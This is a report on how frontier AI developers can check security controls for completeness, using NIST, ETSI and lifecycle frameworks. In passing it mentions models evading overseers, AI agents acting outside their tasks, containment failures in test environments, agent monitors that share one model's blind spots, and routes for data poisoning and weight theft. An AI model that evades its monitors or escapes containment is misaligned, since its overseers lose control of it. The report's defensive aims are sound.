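# Security control frameworks for frontier AI developers: completeness and gap analysis

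## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and what a complete set of controls means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It holds things that other people would like to steal, copy or tamper with, and it protects them with many measures, such as locked server rooms, passwords, approval rules, background checks and software that monitors the network for odd behavior. Security professionals call these measures controls. A security control framework is an organized list of items, which may be activities, outcomes, stages of work or known attacks. A reviewer then records which controls the company has for each item.

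A developer with a long list of security measures needs a way to tell what is missing from it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that it uses more than 100 different controls to protect its model weights. That number is little help in finding gaps, because a hundred controls could all block the same route of attack. The list includes only the controls the developer already has, so finding the missing ones requires a second list to compare it with.

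*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an idea of what the first list tends to contain. It pieces together the safeguards of a generic frontier developer from model cards, risk reports and staff presentations. To protect the weights, this hypothetical developer limits how much data can leave its network, requires more than one person to approve access to the most sensitive assets, lets only listed programs run, issues physical security keys, segments its network and monitors centrally for anomalies. It also watches the AI agents that work for its own staff, first with automated monitors and then with a limited human audit.

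### What there is to protect, and from whom

The assets are more varied than the usual talk of "stealing the model" suggests.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model, and can run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer puts around its public service.
- Training methods and code matter because a rival who learns them saves years of research, and because an intruder who can edit the code can change the model that comes out.
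- Data includes the training set, the test sets and whatever the company keeps of its users' conversations. An attacker who slips material into the training set ("data poisoning") can alter the model's behavior without touching the weights.
- Computing clusters are the halls of specialized chips on which the developer trains and runs its models. The weights sit there in usable form, and the computing time is itself worth stealing.
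- Internally deployed models are the ones that staff use inside the company, often before any public release. Some act as agents that write code and operate systems.
- Test environments are closed-off systems in which the developer tries out abilities such as hacking. Their walls have to keep a model in as well as outsiders out.

Outside attackers, from amateurs to intelligence services, can harm any of these, and so can insiders, who already have access to buildings and systems. Attacks can also come through suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, cited by Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Russia-linked hackers infected 18,000 companies by hiding malicious code in a software supplier's updates. The model itself can also be a threat. Ee and colleagues already counted autonomous, goal-directed AI systems among the possible adversaries.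 *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that California law now requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

Six assets and four sources of harm make 24 pairs, and a control that addresses one pair may do nothing for another. For example, disk encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a drive, but not from an engineer who holds the key.

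### Controls, and the lists that hold them

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure that an organization selects and puts in place to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. For an AI developer, stolen weights are a loss of confidentiality, poisoned data is a loss of integrity, and a cluster outage is a loss of availability.

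The least-privilege control, which NIST numbers AC-6, allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access they need for their assigned tasks. A researcher who evaluates a model needs to send it questions and read the answers, but she doesn't need permission to copy the weights. The wording about processes is older than today's AI agents but fits them well. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a public copy of the control with NIST's commentary, adds that a process should run with no more privilege than the organization's purposes require. Giving an agent all of an engineer's permissions to fix one bug therefore violates AC-6, just as giving an employee too much access would.

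AC-6 comes from a control catalog, a detailed list of possible controls from which an organization selects. The best-known catalog is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. By Ee and colleagues' count, it holds over 1,000 controls in 20 families, including access control (the "AC" in AC-6), personnel security, incident response and supply chain risk management. Some entries are enhancements that strengthen a basic control. For example, one enhancement of AC-6 requires people with powerful accounts to use an ordinary account for ordinary work. NIST keeps revising the catalog. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, lists version 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026.

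Few organizations need every control in the catalog, so NIST offers low, moderate and high baselines, which are preselected sets of controls that serve as starting points for different classes of systems. An organization separately rates how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be, and the worst of the three ratings determines the baseline. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. A developer that rated its weight storage honestly would presumably end up with the high baseline, since one "high" rating is enough. It would then tailor the baseline by adding and dropping controls, and NIST expects it to record a reason and get an official's approval for each control it drops.

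An overlay is a documented set of additions, removals and changes that fits a baseline to a particular technology or threat. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* also allows overlays built without a baseline. A recent example is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets requirements for AI data centers that have to withstand the most capable state attackers. The June 2026 edition describes itself as an overlay on SP 800-53 and has 43 controls across 10 families.

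A profile is a list of the outcomes an organization achieves now (its current profile) or intends to achieve (its target profile). If a developer now notices unusual access to its weights within a week and intends to notice it within an hour, the first outcome belongs in its current profile and the second in its target profile. There are also industry-wide profiles. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), still a preliminary draft, arranges guidance on AI by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

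A gap analysis compares the controls in place with those required and lists which are absent, too weak or unproven. For example, a developer applying least privilege might aim to review all permissions every quarter. If it reviews employees' permissions only once a year, that control is too weak. If it never reviews its AI agents' permissions, that control is absent. If managers believe they removed contractors' old accounts in the spring but nobody can find a record, the removal is unproven.

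### Four things that "complete" can mean

When a company calls its controls complete, it could be making any of four claims, and they are easy to run together.

The weakest claim of completeness is that every category in some framework has at least one control. Checking this reveals empty categories, which are the most obvious kind of gap, but a company can pass with one weak, untested control per category.

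A set of controls has depth if several independent controls address each important risk. Independence is hard to achieve. Ee and colleagues describe a US bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft made two more useless, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several controls at once. The nuclear power industry tries to avoid it by keeping layers independent, adding backups and varying designs, for example by using pumps from two manufacturers in case one model has a hidden fault.

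Ee and colleagues point out that backups help less with software than with hardware, because hardware tends to fail part by part, while software tends to fail through faults in the whole system. Two copies of a flawed program have the same flaw. A developer that requires two approvals for access to the weights has two layers of protection only if the approvals run through separate login systems. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the shared system can approve his own request twice.

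How strong the controls need to be depends on the attacker. Anthropic describes the security measures in its ASL-3 standard (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is the company's scale of safeguards) as protection for model weights against non-state actors. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect against top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The controls may have much the same names in both cases. Two-person approval will probably stop a criminal who has bought one stolen password, but it may well fail against an intelligence service that has recruited one employee and deceived the other. A set of controls can therefore be complete against one attacker and have many gaps against another, which is why the research organization RAND defines its security levels by the attacker each level should resist.

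Effectiveness is the further claim that the controls exist in practice and work. NIST's catalog treats the strength of a control's mechanism and the confidence one can have in it as separate matters. Published lists of controls mostly can't establish effectiveness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's security measures half marks for precision, partly because many of them were aims that no inspector could verify, such as a "layered security strategy". An inspector could verify the same developer's rule that employees must log in with multi-factor authentication by watching them do it. Tests of another kind of safeguard show why such checks matter. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that defenses against misuse varied widely in robustness between providers, and that several frontier models missed even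 a minimal standard.

### Complete according to which list?

All four claims depend on a list that somebody chose. Breadth depends on a list of categories, depth on a list of important risks, and strength on a list of attackers. A test of effectiveness covers only the controls and attacks that the testers thought to include. NIST acknowledges that "no single set of controls" deals with every concern in every situation.

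NIST's own baselines show how much the choice of controls to measure against can matter. NIST built them on stated assumptions and says that they leave out, among other things, insider threats and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, patient attackers who remain in a network. It warns that an organization facing either one will likely need further controls from the catalog. A frontier developer faces both. It could implement every control in the high baseline, accurately report 100 percent, and still lack controls it needs against a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service.

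The same caution applies to lists written for AI. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because those take years to plan. That order is sensible, but a data center with all 43 controls would still need many other protections. Lists also become outdated. Companies once defended mainly the outer boundary of their networks, but cloud computing and remote work have largely removed that boundary, so a perfect score on an old perimeter checklist would now mean little. A claim of completeness is therefore informative only if it includes the list's name and version, the type of attacker considered and the date of the last test.

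### Where the three-way check came from

If every list has blind spots, one remedy is to check against several lists whose blind spots differ. Ee and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI in an October 2023 report, circulated as a preprint from 2024, for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They started from defense in depth, the use of several independent controls against the same risk, and looked first at nuclear power, where the idea is most developed. They decided against copying the nuclear approach because reactors come in a few well-understood designs, accidents follow a fairly standard course, and operators can shut a plant down to a safe state. Cybersecurity seemed a closer match because its systems and threats keep changing and its adversaries deliberately search for weak points.

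Ee and colleagues adapted three ways of checking whether a set of controls is complete from cybersecurity. The functional approach covers the kinds of activity an organization must carry out, such as governance or monitoring. The lifecycle approach covers the stages of a model's development and use. The threat-based approach covers attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which are their aims, their methods and the specific ways they carry out those methods. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach because it had the most material ready for use. They tried the functional and lifecycle checks on the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

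The same control can appear in all three schemes. In a functional scheme, least privilege belongs to the access control family. NIST's commentary applies it to the development, implementation and operation of systems, so it also belongs to several stages of a lifecycle. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links it to particular attacks, including credential dumping, in which an intruder extracts stored login details from a computer. Each check is likely to miss a different kind of gap. A functional check can leave it unclear whether the controls cover a given threat, a lifecycle check can skip matters that belong to no single stage, and a threat-based check is of little use where there is no adversary.

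Ee and colleagues also called breadth a prerequisite of depth. In their procedure, the developer first goes through a comprehensive list of categories, then picks out the ones where failure would be worst, and then adds independent layers of defense to those. That order seems right for a survey, because nobody can pick the most critical categories from a list that lacks some of them. Spending doesn't have to follow the same order. A developer that already knows stolen weights would be its worst outcome shouldn't wait to double its defenses there until it has added controls in every minor category.

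The survey needed a catalog, but Ee and colleagues found that nothing comparable to SP 800-53 existed for the safety and security of frontier AI in 2023. This made it hard to find candidate measures, judge whether a developer's set was complete, or compare developers. Ee and colleagues asked NIST or an industry body to write a catalog.

The finding is now partly out of date. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* fills some of the gap, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, has published guidance on securing AI-enabled systems that starts from SP 800-53. NIST has begun a series of AI overlays and planned to issue a first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but progress has been slower. On October 20, 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (the project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until an executive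 order changed the government's terminology) listed five proposed use cases, a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores credit applications. One of the five use cases, security controls for AI developers, would map the SP 800-53 catalog to the model artifacts that NIST considers critical for security. In January 2026, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* marked that mapping as "resources pending".

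## Checking controls by function and by layer

A functional check starts with the jobs a security program must do, such as setting policy, limiting access, detecting intruders and restoring damaged systems. The reviewer then looks for the controls that do each job. A developer can run this check before a catalog of AI controls is finished, because NIST's Cybersecurity Framework already lists the jobs for organizations of every kind.

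Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, published in February 2024, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST divides these into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is a single sentence describing a result, for example that the company makes, protects and tests backups of its data. NIST leaves the choice of controls open, so two developers can achieve the same result with different controls.

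### From a function down to a single row

The reviewer makes a table with one row for each subcategory. She writes each of the developer's controls beside every outcome it supports. Any rows still blank at the end show where controls may be missing.

The Detect function, for example, covers finding and analyzing possible attacks. It has two categories, Continuous Monitoring (DE.CM) and Adverse Event Analysis (DE.AE). Continuous Monitoring has five subcategories, which cover networks, the physical environment, staff activity, outside service providers and computing systems. The last of these is DE.CM-09. (The numbering has gaps because NIST moved or merged some items from the previous version.) A developer achieves DE.CM-09 by monitoring its hardware, software, runtime environments and their data for signs of trouble. A runtime environment is the setting in which a program runs, such as the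 isolated virtual machine where an AI agent executes code it has written.

A log of every process that reads the model weights and a program that checks an agent's commands both belong in the DE.CM-09 row. A camera in the server hall belongs in DE.CM-02, the row for the physical environment. If the developer keeps the log but doesn't watch its agents, the DE.CM-09 row will have an entry but still contain a gap. The reviewer can avoid missing that gap by filling in a separate copy of the table for each kind of asset. The six kinds described earlier make 636 rows. Many of them won't apply, but it's better to cross those out deliberately than to risk overlooking one that does.

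The table below sorts the eight safeguards of the generic frontier developer described earlier, placing each under the function it mostly serves.

| Function | Aim | Subcategories | Safeguards that fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set, communicate and oversee security strategy and policy | 31 | None |
| Identify | Understand the company's current risks | 21 | None |
| Protect | Use safeguards against those risks | 22 | Limit on outbound data; approval by more than one person; running only listed programs; physical security keys; network segmentation |
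| Detect | Find and analyze possible attacks | 11 | Central monitoring for anomalies; automated monitors for AI agents; limited human audit of agents |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | 13 | None |
| Recover | Restore affected assets and operations | 8 | None |

The four empty functions contain 73 of the 106 subcategories. Frontier developers may still have security policies and incident plans in these areas, because the list comes from public documents, and companies have more reason to publicize a limit on outbound data than a procedure for restoring servers. A reviewer can use the gaps to decide what to ask. Has management decided how much risk of theft it will accept (GV.RM-02)? Does anyone assess the risk when a team changes a model or its configuration (ID.RA-07)? Does anyone check that a backup is intact before restoring from it (RC.RP-03)?

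A single coverage percentage can hide a function with no controls. A developer with a control for every subcategory except the eight under Recover could report 92 percent coverage but have no plan for restoring its systems.

Much of the work is reading policies and interview notes and deciding which outcomes they support. NIST has proposed using AI for some of this. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes draft guidance from August 2026 that includes sample prompts. One prompt has a model sort a company's policies into areas that are aligned with the framework, partially aligned, misaligned or not addressed. Another has it match documents to outcomes and record the gaps. NIST cautions that these examples are not assessment methods and that qualified people should review the output. A policy document is evidence of what a company intends to do,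 so a model that reads only documents can't establish whether anyone does it.

### NIST's version for AI

The framework is worded generally, so developers have to work out what each outcome means for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 subcategories and adds advice where AI makes a difference. The advice covers three focus areas: protecting AI systems and their data and supply chains ("Secure"), using AI to improve a company's own security ("Defend"), and withstanding attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

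Each subcategory has a separate priority in each focus area. Priority 1 is high, meaning the organization should usually address the outcome first, as far as its resources allow. Priority 2 is moderate and comes next. Priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low, since an organization should consider every subcategory.

Their row for DE.CM-09 begins with a general point, that AI can operate autonomously and so organizations should monitor all their internal AI systems for unusual activity. The rest of the row gives a priority and some advice for each focus area:

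- Secure has priority 1. AI can create and alter data, and can write and run its own code, so organizations need new monitoring to track what it does. They may also monitor inputs and outputs for hostile inputs or odd behavior. For AI activity that a human starts, standard practices apply.
- Defend has priority 1. AI tools can flag anomalies and connect suspicious events faster than people can, and teams of agents can watch a network. The organization should in turn watch its AI systems for signs such as unexpected file writes.
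- Thwart has priority 2. Attackers' AI may use the victim's own computing resources, so the organization should monitor those resources too.

The row also lists 12 controls from SP 800-53 that can support the outcome, including system monitoring (SI-04) and audit record generation (AU-12). A reviewer can therefore go from a function to a category, then to an outcome, and then to specific controls to look for. The neighboring row on network monitoring, DE.CM-01, includes a suggestion to log the traffic of AI systems separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system triggered an event.

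The priority ratings are less reliable than the rows themselves. Megas and colleagues call the rating "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgment, and they expect organizations to change the ratings to fit their own risks. Under Secure, 7 of the 22 Protect outcomes have priority 1, compared with 2 of the 11 Detect outcomes, 2 of the 13 Respond outcomes and none of the 8 Recover outcomes. A developer that strictly followed the ratings would build its protections first and leave recovery until late.

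The ratings also fit frontier developers poorly, because the draft is for anyone who uses AI. Its examples include restaurants that forecast demand and insurers that set premiums. Control of physical access (PR.AA-06) has only priority 3 under Secure, and protection of data in transit (PR.DS-02) has priority 3 in all three focus areas. Those ratings may be reasonable for a restaurant chain, but an intruder entering the server hall or someone sending the weights out over the network would be among the worst things that could happen to a frontier developer. Such a developer should therefore keep NIST's rows and set its own priorities.

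It should also note which version it used. The draft, NIST Internal Report 8596, came out on December 16, 2025, with comments due by January 30, 2026. *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reported that NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. In late 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft.

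NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026, and that August it published reports on two earlier workshops. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers the first workshop. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January 2026 meeting on the draft, where one theme was how stable the profile would remain.

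The "SI" in the project's new name stands for "super intelligence". President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to adopt the term. Agencies don't have to alter documents they have already issued, according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. NIST still lists the December draft under its original title, so the document is correctly called the "Cyber AI Profile", while the project is now called the "Cyber SI Profile". The profile's scope hasn't changed. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, "SI" covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, not only hypothetical systems that outthink people.

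### Strengths and limits of the functional check

The functional check is good at finding activities that nobody has taken on. Ee and colleagues value it for categories such as governance and insider security, which help against many threats, including unforeseen ones. When they applied functional and lifecycle checks to the 2023 White House commitments, they found significant room to add governance practices that build a culture of risk management, pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. Checking against a list of known attacks might well have missed the governance gap, because a lack of governance is not an attack technique.

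The check also stays useful as technology changes. NIST's DE.CM-09 doesn't mention AI agents but still covers them. In six of the eight Recover rows, Megas and colleagues' only advice under Secure is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That may be partly because the draft is unfinished, but it also makes sense, since a company should verify a restored system whatever that system does.

A control written into a row years ago can go out of date. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a report from a NIST workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants, warning that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when companies apply them to AI. Participants said that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders can react. A plan that has an on-call engineer approve each containment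 step would fill several Respond rows but might still be too slow. NIST now plans to update its main incident response guide and develop voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training and evaluation.

A full set of Recover rows is much less useful against theft than against sabotage. Megas and colleagues describe ways to recover an AI system that range from restoring data from a backup to retraining the model completely. These methods all repair damage to the developer's own systems, but none can retrieve a copy of the weights that someone else already has.

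The most serious weakness of the functional check is that it doesn't follow an attacker's route. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, which fills the row on access permissions (PR.AA-05). An intruder who can alter the software that runs the model doesn't need approval, because that software already holds the weights in memory and, with a few changes, could send them out in small pieces. The table has rows for permissions, unauthorized software and network protection, but it doesn't show how an intruder could use a weakness in one to get around a control in another.

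### Why another layer may add little

A table of functions can also make coverage look more complete than it is. Of the 13 Respond rows in the Cyber AI Profile, 12 list the same SP 800-53 control, incident handling (IR-04), as a way to support the outcome. A developer could fill in those 12 rows with one incident handling procedure. If that procedure depends on a chat system that the attacker has shut down, the developer loses its coverage of all 12.

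Checking by layer can find such weak points. For each of the worst possible outcomes, the reviewer lists the controls that would all have to fail for the harm to occur, then looks for anything those controls share. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of defense in depth, which Ee and colleagues adapt for AI, calls for layers that are independent and redundant and for key safety functions that are "redundant and diverse". Redundancy means that more than one control can do the job. Diversity means that the controls work in different ways. Independence means that whatever defeats one control doesn't also defeat or weaken the others.

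A door with two identical locks that open with the same key has redundancy but not diversity or independence. Replacing one of the locks with a combination lock adds diversity. If a guard keeps the key and the written combination in the same drawer, the locks still aren't independent.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011 shows how much can depend on whether backups are independent of one another. An earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for came over the sea wall. It flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The plant had plenty of redundant equipment, but a single flood could disable nearly all of it. Some air-cooled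 generators in a different building stayed dry, but two of these were useless because their switchgear had flooded. A third, at reactor 6, kept working and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for common-cause failures like this one. Suppose that each of three layers fails 10 percent of the time. If the layers are fully independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this fraction beta (β). With p as the failure rate of a single layer, the chance that all three fail is roughly

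βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term, the shared part, is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The second term, the chance that all three layers fail separately, is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07 percent. The total is 1.07 percent, almost 11 times the figure for independent layers. Changing the exponent gives the result for other numbers of layers.

| Layers | All fail, if fully independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
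|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With a shared cause, the fourth layer barely lowers the total, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 1 percent. With three layers, cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the total to about 0.59 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, because hardly anyone in security knows p or β. A pump manufacturer can run many pumps for thousands of hours and count how often they break, but a developer has few comparable incidents to count and may never learn of a successful theft. Its systems also change constantly, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's software. And a control's failure rate depends on the attacker.

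Unlike waves, attackers can also try again after a failure, learn from it, and search for whatever the layers have in common. A β estimated from accidents would therefore probably be too low for attacks.

Even without reliable numbers, the formula is useful because it directs attention to what the layers share. A limit on outbound data, approval by two people and monitoring for anomalies protect the weights in different ways, but one administrator account may be able to raise the limit, change the approval rules and switch off the monitoring. An intruder who takes over that account defeats all three controls, and a fourth under the same account wouldn't help much. Giving the monitoring to a separate team with its own accounts and log server would probably help more, even though it adds no layer. The reviewer should check the other things that layers commonly share in the same way, including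 login systems, suppliers, power and staff.

AI adds some shared causes of failure. Megas and colleagues mention security teams that are trying out groups of AI agents that defend a network and check one another. If the agents are copies of one model, an input that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, so the checks may add little protection against it. Backup copies of a model can have the same problem. Megas and colleagues point out that a flaw in the current model may also exist in its predecessors, and that building a replacement without the flaw may be hard. A developer that plans to fall back on an older model after an attack should first test whether the same attack works on it.

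## Checking controls by stage of the model's life

The lifecycle method checks the controls at each stage of a model's life, from training on a cluster, through testing of copies by evaluators and use by employees, to deployment for customers on other machines. Unlike a table of functions, it can show whether a control that protects the weights in one place still protects them after someone moves them.

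The reviewer first divides development into stages. For each stage, she lists the assets present and every person, program and AI agent that can read, change, copy or run them. Then, for each handover of an asset from one stage to the next, she asks who gains access, who should lose it, and how the receiving team can tell that it has the file the other team sent.

When one team cleans a dataset and another trains on it, the first team needs permission to edit the data, but the training software only needs to read it. The edit permission should therefore end at the handover. If nobody removes it, a member of the first team can add poisoned examples after the poisoning checks are finished. A functional table could list a working access control and a working poisoning check without revealing this gap.

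### Six stages

Ee and colleagues proposed six stages in 2023. They adapted a general AI lifecycle from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and added details of how frontier developers work. They gave several activities for each stage, including these:

- **Plan and design.** The developer chooses the model's scope and architecture. It can also write down the security requirements that the model must meet before work may proceed.
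- **Collect and process data.** The developer gathers and filters the training data and checks that nobody has tampered with it.
- **Train and align.** The developer trains a base model and then adjusts its behavior. It uses a secure cluster and limits access to the base weights.
- **Evaluate and mitigate.** Testers try to provoke harmful behavior in a safe environment, and the developer fixes what they find.
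- **Staged deployment.** The developer releases the model to trusted parties first. It decides which information, such as weights or training details, would be unsafe to publish.
- **Operate and monitor.** The developer watches for anomalies and misuse, and restricts access if necessary.

Ee and colleagues then sorted the seven main White House commitments of July 2023 into these stages. Two belonged to evaluation, and one each to planning, deployment and operation. The other two, on information sharing and on protecting the weights, applied to several stages. No commitment was specific to data collection or training, although the one on protecting weights matters there too.

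### Shifting left

Engineers call dealing with security early "shifting left" because diagrams of software development usually run from left to right. Ee and colleagues give several reasons to do it. An early fix is usually cheaper because fewer other parts depend on the flawed one. Some attacks, such as data poisoning, also happen early, and a test at the end may not reveal them. Some late controls also need early preparation. For example, if engineers think about security logs only after they have written the code, important events may be hard to record or interpret.

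A developer that copies millions of web pages for training data can easily record each page's address and the time of copying. If someone later reports that attackers poisoned a certain site during a certain week, the developer can use these records to check whether it copied the poisoned version. Reconstructing the records after training would be difficult and perhaps impossible.

There are limits to how early in a model's life this work can be done. Ee and colleagues suggest borrowing the detailed software requirements used for aircraft, but they acknowledge that this would take substantial innovation, because those techniques largely depend on people being able to read the code. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way to learn how it will behave. A developer may also not know which dangerous abilities a model has until after training it. Before training starts, though, the developer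 can still build the isolated test environment and decide who will have access, so these protections are ready when the first results come in.

### Two frameworks in current use

ETSI, a European standards body, groups the 13 principles in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, into five phases of an AI system's life. Secure design has four principles, secure development five, secure deployment one, secure maintenance two and secure end of life one. ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and published it that month. Some accounts give a later date because the standard was announced on January 15, 2026, as CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* notes.

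The standard grew out of the UK government's voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), which the government published on January 31, 2025, and planned to submit to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI (2025) announced an intermediate version in April, which divided the 13 principles into 72 smaller ones that an organization can track. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* acknowledges that international frameworks do not define the AI lifecycle consistently. For example, ETSI puts data, training and most testing into one development phase, while Ee and colleagues divide them into three stages. ETSI also includes an end-of-life phase that is missing from Ee and colleagues' list.

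*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), or SP 800-218A, is NIST's guidance for AI developers. It adds AI material to NIST's general framework for writing secure software and has 20 practices containing 48 tasks. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* describes the four groups of practices: preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities.

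These groups overlap in time. A developer has to protect its software throughout, and it may have to respond to a vulnerability while a model is still in training. A reviewer who uses SP 800-218A for a lifecycle check therefore has to assign each task to one or more stages herself. She will find no tasks for the last stages, because Booth and colleagues leave the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope.

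ETSI sets four main requirements for the training stage. The developer must keep an inventory of its assets and how they connect. It must train and tune models in dedicated environments, with technical controls that keep them separate and enforce least privilege. Non-public training data may be present only in those environments. The developer must also document where public training data came from and how it obtained and used that data. Where weights could be confidential, it must give them "proportionate protections", so a reviewer has to work out what is proportionate.

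ETSI says the developer "shall" do all of these, which in its standards marks a requirement. It uses "should" for recommendations, which include recording the address and time of each copied web page and using independent security testers. A reviewer needs to distinguish the two, since a developer can meet the standard without following the recommendations.

Booth and colleagues are more specific about weights. They recommend allowing only indirect access, in which a researcher sends requests to a service that runs the model and never opens the weight file. They also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. They recommend keeping weights apart from training data, monitoring training activity continuously, and storing reward models separately. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, so whoever alters it can change what the main model learns. They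 also recommend analyzing the data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training.

Six of the 48 tasks have no equivalent in NIST's general software framework. Three concern data integrity, one data protection, one weight protection, and one the monitoring of development environments. All six apply during training, which suggests that ordinary software guidance had the most gaps there. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to track exactly how a set of weights was produced. They ask developers to document the parts that secure practices don't cover, which would produce a partial list of gaps.

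Neither framework can replace the other at this stage. ETSI has firm requirements but its wording on weights is vague, while Booth and colleagues give better detail but describe their guidance as a starting point and not a checklist. NIST's general software framework is also due to change. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) released a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* for comment in December 2025, though NIST's project page still defined the framework by version 1.1 in April 2026.

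### Following one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Large training runs take a long time and machines fail, so developers save checkpoints regularly and restart from the latest one if necessary. The table shows four places a checkpoint passes through in a simplified example of a developer.

| Place | Who or what can reach it | Control to set or change on arrival |
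|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software, the few engineers who run the job, cluster administrators | Let the training software write the file; give people indirect access only |
| Evaluation | Test software, the developer's evaluators, outside testers | Verify the file and make it read-only; cut the test environment off from other systems |
| Internal use | Many employees, AI agents working for them, staff who monitor the agents | Give each person and agent separate permissions; log what they do; keep agents away from weights and training systems |
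| Public serving | Serving software and its operators, the cloud provider's administrators, customers through an interface | Limit how fast customers can query the model; restrict who can change the serving software; delete copies no longer needed |

The groups that can reach the model have different kinds of access. An administrator may be able to copy the model file, while a customer can only send the model text and read its replies. The reviewer should note which kind of access each group has, because limiting customers' queries does not stop an administrator from copying the file.

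When the checkpoint moves to evaluation, the main new control is a check that it is still the same file. The training system computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The evaluation system recomputes the hash and compares the two, and the serving system should later do the same. Otherwise, an intruder could put a modified model into service in place of the one evaluators approved.

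ETSI requires hashes for components that a developer makes available to "other stakeholders". This may not cover a transfer between two teams in the same company. Booth and colleagues list hashes and digital signatures among the further protections for weights without that limit, so their version is safer to use here. The test environment also has to keep the model contained, and containment failed at more than one developer in 2026.

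The move to internal use probably brings the largest increase in the number of people and programs inside the company that can use the model. ETSI treats a company that deploys its own model internally as both a developer and a "system operator", so the company must test the system before deploying it and log the actions of the system and its users. It must also assess the risk of any permission the model has on other systems and grant only the permissions its function requires (least privilege).

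To serve a model to the public, the developer copies the weights onto many machines that constantly exchange data with outsiders. ETSI requires controls against attacks through the customer interface and gives rate limits as an example. It also recommends checking that users can't work out secret details of the model from its answers.

The list of who can reach the model has to include contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites a reported breach at Anthropic that April. An unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. A review of that handover would need to cover the contractor's accounts as well as Anthropic's own.

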